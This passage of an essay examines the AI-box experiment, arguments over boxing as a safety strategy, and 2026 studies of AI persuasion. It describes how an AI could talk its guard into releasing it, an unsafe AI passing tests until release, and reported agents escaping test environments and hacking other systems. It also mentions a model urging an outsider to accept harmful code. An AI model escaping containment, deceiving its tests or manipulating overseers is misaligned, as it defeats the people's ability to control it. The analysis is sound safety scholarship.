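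As a compromise, a commenter on Datawitch's post proposed that a trusted third party read the logs and publish answers to a few questions, such as whether the AI player had offered a bribe or the gatekeeper had wanted publicity. Players had already tried something similar. Alexei read the logs of Tuxedage's anonymous opponent and confirmed that both sides had followed the rules, and another reader did the same for the SoundLogic game. Neither reported how hard the gatekeeper had tried to resist, which Finney had wanted to establish in 2002 by questioning gatekeepers in public beforehand. A reader who also reported the gatekeeper's effort would remove much of the doubt while keeping the conversation private.

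### Who plays, and who reports it

The gatekeepers were volunteers, not a random sample of people, and they often wanted to see how an AI player could win. That gave them a reason to keep listening, and several stayed on after they could have stopped. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* argues that people in AI safety make especially poor guards because they have thought a great deal about strange AI scenarios and are unusually willing to change their minds when they hear a new argument. It recommends people with a simple morality that they seldom question, such as prison guards or spies.

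Its evidence is that prisoners rarely talk their way out of jail, even when they are cleverer than their guards. A commenter replied that a prisoner has little to offer, and that a guard who frees one will almost certainly be caught. Arenamontanus had argued similarly that the institution around the guard checks decisions and punishes disloyalty. These arguments explain the success of prisons without assuming that guards are especially stubborn, so they weaken the case for choosing guards by temperament. They also suggest that a lone gatekeeper who risks nothing is a poor model of a well-run box.

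RationalWiki attributes Yudkowsky's record to a different kind of selection, claiming that he beat his "acolytes" and lost to outsiders. McFadzean hardly fits this explanation, because he rejected the claim that Yudkowsky was trying to demonstrate.

The reporting is selective too. Yudkowsky's page about the games lists only his two wins from 2002. Gatekeepers may not bother to report a win they thought was certain. A commenter on Datawitch's post raised this possibility after admitting to an unreported win, and another mentioned an easy win from about 2015. AI players who lost may also prefer to say nothing.

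DaemonicSigil guessed that the tactic that beat Double would work on 15% of LessWrong users, and Double remarked that even a mediocre strategy will win eventually if a player keeps using it. At 15% a game, someone who played seven times would have about a 68% chance of winning at least once. If only that win became public, the tactic would look far more effective than it was.

### Shulman's explanation

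Shulman, the only gatekeeper to release Yudkowsky in the high-stakes games, later said he had gone into his game intending to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He suspected that Wallace and D. Alex had cared more about their money. He thought Yudkowsky could not beat anyone with a real motive outside the game to win, whether money or status, and had become overconfident after beating Shulman.

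This is plausible, but five games are too few to establish it. Two losses can fall among five games in ten ways. If they fell at random, both would land in the three high-stakes games with probability 3/10, which is unsurprising. They would land in exactly the two games that Shulman singles out with probability 1/10, but he drew the line between indifferent and motivated gatekeepers after he knew who had won. The two losses were also Yudkowsky's last two games, so an explanation based on the order of play fits equally well. For example, Yudkowsky might have grown tired, or later opponents might have been better prepared.

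The games played by other people partly support Shulman. Datawitch played for no money and gave in, while Alexei and the anonymous bidder had hundreds of dollars at stake and held out. But DaemonicSigil also held out, with no money involved. Alexei's payment would also have gone to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and someone who pays to play this game may not much mind giving to that cause. A commenter on Datawitch's post suggested a better incentive, making a losing gatekeeper pay a charity they would rather not support.

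People disagree about whether such stakes make the game more realistic. A real AI's guard would have far more to lose than a few hundred dollars. But a bet gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse even when release would be the right choice in the story. One commenter concluded that a game without money is the most realistic kind. Shulman answered that real guards would have strong incentives both to keep the AI boxed and to release it, since a friendly AI could do enormous good. If his explanation is right, the games show that people give in when refusing is worth little to them. Whether that applies to a real guard depends on what the guard expects to happen after a release.

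### What a win or a loss can prove

One genuine win is enough to show that a person can be wrongly confident of resisting persuasion. The later games support this well. Datawitch knew the rules allowed a flat refusal, planned to rely on it, and still gave in. Tarwedge's case is probably the best evidence because anyone can read most of the conversation. Even Alexei, who won, concluded that being unable to think of a persuasive argument is a terrible way to estimate one's chances of being persuaded.

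The AI player won five of the eleven games listed above. With Yudkowsky's three wins in five games, the total is eight out of sixteen, which matches the claim in *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* that the AI wins about half the time. This record does not show that people usually give in. Nor does it give a success rate for people in general, because two players account for twelve of the sixteen games and a handful of unreported results could change the figure substantially in either direction. Tuxedage advised gatekeepers that by default they should win.

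A human's win is much stronger evidence about whether a superintelligence would succeed than a human's loss is. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a superintelligence could persuade a particular gatekeeper, and that if it could, a human would succeed one time in ten. If a superintelligence could not persuade the gatekeeper, neither could a human. When a human tries and fails, the estimate should fall only to about 47%. A genuine human win should raise it to 100%, since a superintelligence could say whatever the human said.

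That 100% applies to the same gatekeeper playing the same game. A critic told Datawitch that it is harder to apply to a real box, because Datawitch knew that releasing Ra would not unleash anything dangerous. Datawitch replied that the game is also much easier for the gatekeeper, who faces a human for a few hours instead of a superintelligence every working day. Both points are right, and nobody has measured which difference matters more.

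The rules on test results and outside advice also give the AI player advantages that a real boxed AI might not have. pinkgothic thought Tarwedge would make a great gatekeeper in real life, where he could take a break and ask for advice.

Yudkowsky called his own results anecdotal, and the later games are anecdotal too. Arenamontanus wanted someone to run the test properly, perhaps with a group of guards, and publish full transcripts with only the most sensitive material removed. He expected this to be hard to arrange because many people interested in AI ethics had already convinced themselves and thought they had better uses for their time.

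## Boxing as a safety strategy, from the 2008 argument to the systems of 2026

The AI-box game isolates one weakness of boxing, which is that the guard can change their mind. Anyone relying on a real box would also need to get useful work out of the AI and decide when, if ever, to release it. Critics of boxing think these aims conflict, and most of their case doesn't depend on the game.

### The case against relying on a box

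A box with a text screen is only as secure as the person reading the screen. Engineers can cut the network cable and shield the hardware, but the reader has colleagues and an internet connection, and acts on what the AI writes. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued in 1993 that this made confinement impractical. He asked readers to imagine themselves shut in a house, with masters who thought a million times more slowly. Over several years of their own time, he argued, the captives could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. The masters would never have to choose to release anyone, whereas in the AI-box experiment only a deliberate release counts.

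Letting nothing out would make the AI useless, because the things it is built to produce, such as a drug formula or a computer program, have to leave the box and affect the world. The benefits and the dangers pass through the same channel, so narrowing it reduces both.

People who plan to release a boxed AI some day also need a reliable test of whether it is safe. Suppose the programmers think their AI has a 50% chance of being safe, and they give it tests that a safe AI would pass 95% of the time. If an unsafe AI is too weak to hide its goals and would pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the AI is safe to about 90%. But an unsafe AI that understands the tests could behave well until its release. If it would pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the chance only to about 51%. The tests are therefore least informative for the most capable systems, where checking is most important.

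### How defenders of boxing reply

One reply is to require several people to agree before anyone can open the box. If each of five guards would give in half the time, independently of the others, all five would give in only about 3% of the time. The guards could also take breaks, compare notes and watch one another.

The calculation fails if the guards are not independent. An argument that persuades one guard may persuade the rest, and a guard who has changed sides can keep arguing for release when the AI is not there. Yudkowsky's side would add that people other than the guards could also press for release. In the story told on SL4 in 2001, an AI's grateful visitors want it released, and the storyteller then asks what the board of directors, the government or a system administrator with a backup tape would do. Still, several guards should be much safer than one against an AI that is only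 somewhat more persuasive than a human.

Another reply is to restrict the AI's output. An AI that can send only *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible messages, so one that answers yes or no has two, and neither can contain an argument. An AI might also pick from a short list of answers that people wrote in advance. A subtler design removes the motive to manipulate. People read only some of the AI's answers, and a machine later grades the rest against the facts. The AI earns its reward only for the unread answers, so it gains nothing by influencing a reader. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group, mentions a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to use cryptography to stop an AI from interacting with its surroundings.

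These designs do not depend on anyone's willpower, so they are harder to dismiss than a promise to say no. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that people cannot check any output powerful enough to make the world safe from other superintelligences. Even a one-bit answer can be a lie, so someone who asks an AI they do not trust whether a complicated plan is safe will learn little from "yes". His short story "That Alien Message" adds that a fast enough mind could learn a great deal about its captors from very little data. Restricting the channel therefore works best when people can verify the answer, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can check, and helps much less with advice on how to run a country.

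Shulman, who had let Yudkowsky out of the box, made the most modest defence of boxing. He supported "boxing/capacity controls of some kinds" and thought they would work better on systems that were only modestly superintelligent, but they seemed to need few resources and might help with a wider range. He thought the game provided "a bit of evidence" against boxing but did not show that it was useless, especially if the term is read broadly. He added that almost everyone he had talked to at the Singularity Institute and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute agreed with him. LessWrong's *ai boxing containment* also grants that boxing may add some safety.

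Yudkowsky could accept most of this, since he objected to people who planned to rely on the box. He would still worry that the box would replace work on the AI's goals instead of supplementing it, because a team with a box feels safer and puts less effort into those goals. That is a reason to watch how people use a box but a poor reason to do without one, since even a team that expected to get the goals right would need somewhere to test its work.

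### Chalmers, Armstrong and Bostrom

The philosopher David Chalmers brought boxing into academic philosophy. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's account of one of his talks, Chalmers thought simulated evolution was the most likely route to AI far beyond human intelligence. He thought it would also be the safest route if people ran the evolution inside a virtual world, because they could control the outcome. He called this a "leakproof singularity", using "singularity" to mean an explosive growth in machine intelligence.

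He was much less hopeful in his 2010 paper. He wrote that "a truly leakproof singularity is impossible, or at least pointless", since an AI is of no use to people who cannot observe it, and observing it lets information out. The AI could tell its makers about the diseases it would cure if they gave it access to the outside world, and a sufficiently advanced one could work out from human psychology which messages would get it released. To have any hope of containing it, its makers would also have to keep information from getting in, which means not talking to it and not letting it read human texts, from which it could learn how people think.

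Chalmers still recommended virtual worlds for the early stages, when the systems would be weaker and people might have time to study them. He thought this almost certainly safer than giving an AI a body. Much like Shulman, he concluded that a box is probably hopeless against the most powerful systems but worth having before they arrive. He mentioned Yudkowsky's games only in a footnote to his claim that a far superior AI that communicated with people would leave if it wanted to.

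Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, examined the Oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions. An Oracle loses the least from being boxed, because it has less need of hands or a network connection than other AIs do. They analysed ways to control one and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but "remains potentially dangerous". They cite Yudkowsky's page on the games and thank him, Shulman and Hanson for their help. Sandberg was the Extropian who had considered running the game with a committee.

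Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute, discussed boxing at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). John Danaher, summarizing the book for IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, writes that Bostrom divides safety methods into those that limit what an AI can do and those that shape what it wants. Boxing is one of four methods in the first group, along with giving the AI incentives to behave, stunting its abilities and setting tripwires that detect dangerous activity. Any of the four would have to be in place before the AI became superintelligent, because afterwards it might be too powerful to constrain.

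Bostrom recommended such limits only as a supplement to giving the AI good goals. He suggested building several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only when all of them agreed. This would catch an oracle with a private agenda, but not if all the oracles had acquired the same one. He also cites the games, though his argument does not depend on them. The academic works use the games mostly as an illustration.

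### How persuasive AI has become

When Yudkowsky ran his AI-box experiments, nobody could test a persuasive machine, so a human had to play the AI. Researchers can now test AI persuasion directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, that compared leading AI models with human persuaders. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for around 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI.

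The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further than they did. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. Many of the debaters practised against the AI and then competed again, but still lost.

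The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus people gave to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, more than three times the canvassers' increase of just under 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and its persuasiveness hardly depended on whether they were true. When the researchers limited its messages to about 50 words and made it wait 92 seconds before replying, it made about 12 claims and only tied with the debaters who had practised. This supports restricting the channel, but only up to a point, because the restricted AI still moved opinion by nearly 10 points, compared with about 14 without the restrictions.

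Milder limits on what an AI can say may not make it less persuasive. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, roughly halving the length of the AI's messages did not detectably weaken their effect. Removing its instruction to persuade did not detectably weaken the effect either, provided the AI could still offer relevant facts and counterarguments. Even if a guard forbids an AI to argue for its release, the information it supplies might therefore still change the guard's mind.

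Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested covert persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert campaign moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

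The researchers concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found a similar gap in politics. When one American campaign used chatbots to text voters before the 2026 midterm elections, only 1.7% of those it targeted replied. Tadepalli points out that people in experiments volunteered their attention, which persuaders elsewhere have to win.

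This is less reassuring about a boxed AI than about an election. A guard assigned to read the AI's output has to pay attention, as the game's rules also require, and so is more like the volunteers than the voters. The covert result is more reassuring because it suggests that an AI doing ordinary work cannot easily change a person's mind through occasional remarks. But it comes from one policy and one chatbot, and a superintelligence could raise the subject itself.

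Neither experiment tested a guard who had resolved to refuse. The participants had no duty to keep their opinion, and nobody had warned them that their partner might be dangerous. They also lost little or nothing by changing their minds, as even the donations came out of a £1 windfall. Most of the measurements tracked movement along a scale, but a gatekeeper either opens the box or keeps it shut, and someone can move 14 points towards release and still refuse. The averages are also little guide to the most easily persuaded guard, who matters most if any one guard can open the box.

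However, the AI had less freedom than an AI player. Hackenburg and colleagues told it to persuade people by giving them information, and the conversations lasted minutes instead of hours. It also wasn't a superintelligence and couldn't offer a cure for cancer.

An earlier experiment came closer to testing a motivated guard. Clark, in *Import AI 414*, describes a quiz in which 1,242 Americans could earn a bonus for accurate answers while a paid human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer their answers. Claude was better at leading people to both right and wrong answers. A financial reason to resist was therefore not enough, which counts a little against Shulman's explanation of Yudkowsky's losses. But these people wanted to be accurate, so they had reason to listen to a partner who might know the answer. They also became harder to persuade as the quiz went on.

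Training and selecting guards might help too. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief lesson about AI gave people some protection. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) studied 770 people who discussed polarising topics with AI models and concluded, in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, that only some people are open to such persuasion. If so, the operators of a box could choose guards who resist it, although a method that identifies people who resist today's models might fail with better ones.

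In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) judges that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. The lab experiments have made Yudkowsky's premise more plausible, because AI can now change people's minds by text better than human experts can. How much further that ability can go, and whether it can overcome a firm refusal, are still matters of judgement.

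### The return of GPT-4o

A real case from 2025 is closer to the story of the grateful visitors than to the game. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o's warm and flattering manner, and they protested. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

People disagree about the model's role. Some suspect that the model orchestrated the campaign, because they thought they recognised its writing style in users' complaints. A simpler explanation is that users who wanted it back asked for its help with their complaints, as they did with everything else. A model that encourages whatever its users want will also encourage them to demand its return, even if it has no plan to survive. Other users may have found it more useful or better company than its replacement.

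The protests show that affection for an AI can change a company's decision about it, even if the AI never asks for anything. But GPT-4o was not in a box, and no guard had orders to refuse. OpenAI had been selling access to the model for more than a year, and bringing it back cost the company little and pleased its customers. The company kept control throughout and retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

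### The imagined box and deployed systems

The debate of 2002 assumed that the builders of a powerful AI would start by sealing it off. In 2019 Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, still wrote that if developers knew superintelligence was only a decade away, they should build an oracle with no internet access and tight limits on its answers. Companies instead connected their models to the internet and sold access to them. They also trained the models on huge amounts of human writing, the information that Chalmers wanted to keep from a boxed AI.

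The companies opened their systems without needing to be persuaded, because an open system is more useful and earns more money, and a firm that kept its models sealed would lose customers to its rivals. Chalmers had warned in 2010 that competition might lead developers to ignore safety constraints, but most of the debate about boxing was over whether a box could contain an AI. Whether anyone would want to use one turned out to matter at least as much. Defenders can fairly reply that these models were not superintelligent, and that releasing weaker systems lets people find their faults before stronger ones arrive.

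Developers now use boxes mainly as test environments, where they run a model before release or give it risky tasks. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left such environments and hacked other systems, and Reuters reported in December that the European Commission planned to investigate both companies. As far as the disclosures show, no agent had to persuade a guard to release it. The cases are therefore evidence about technical containment, which the AI-box game assumes to be perfect, and neither support nor weaken the argument that an AI could persuade its guard.

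Persuasion did play a part in another incident that summer. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that went beyond its instructions in a test and tried to persuade an outsider to accept harmful code. The outsider was not guarding anything, and Yudkowsky's rules had excluded such targets. The institute is a British government body that tests AI systems, and several of its researchers worked on the experiments with debaters and canvassers.
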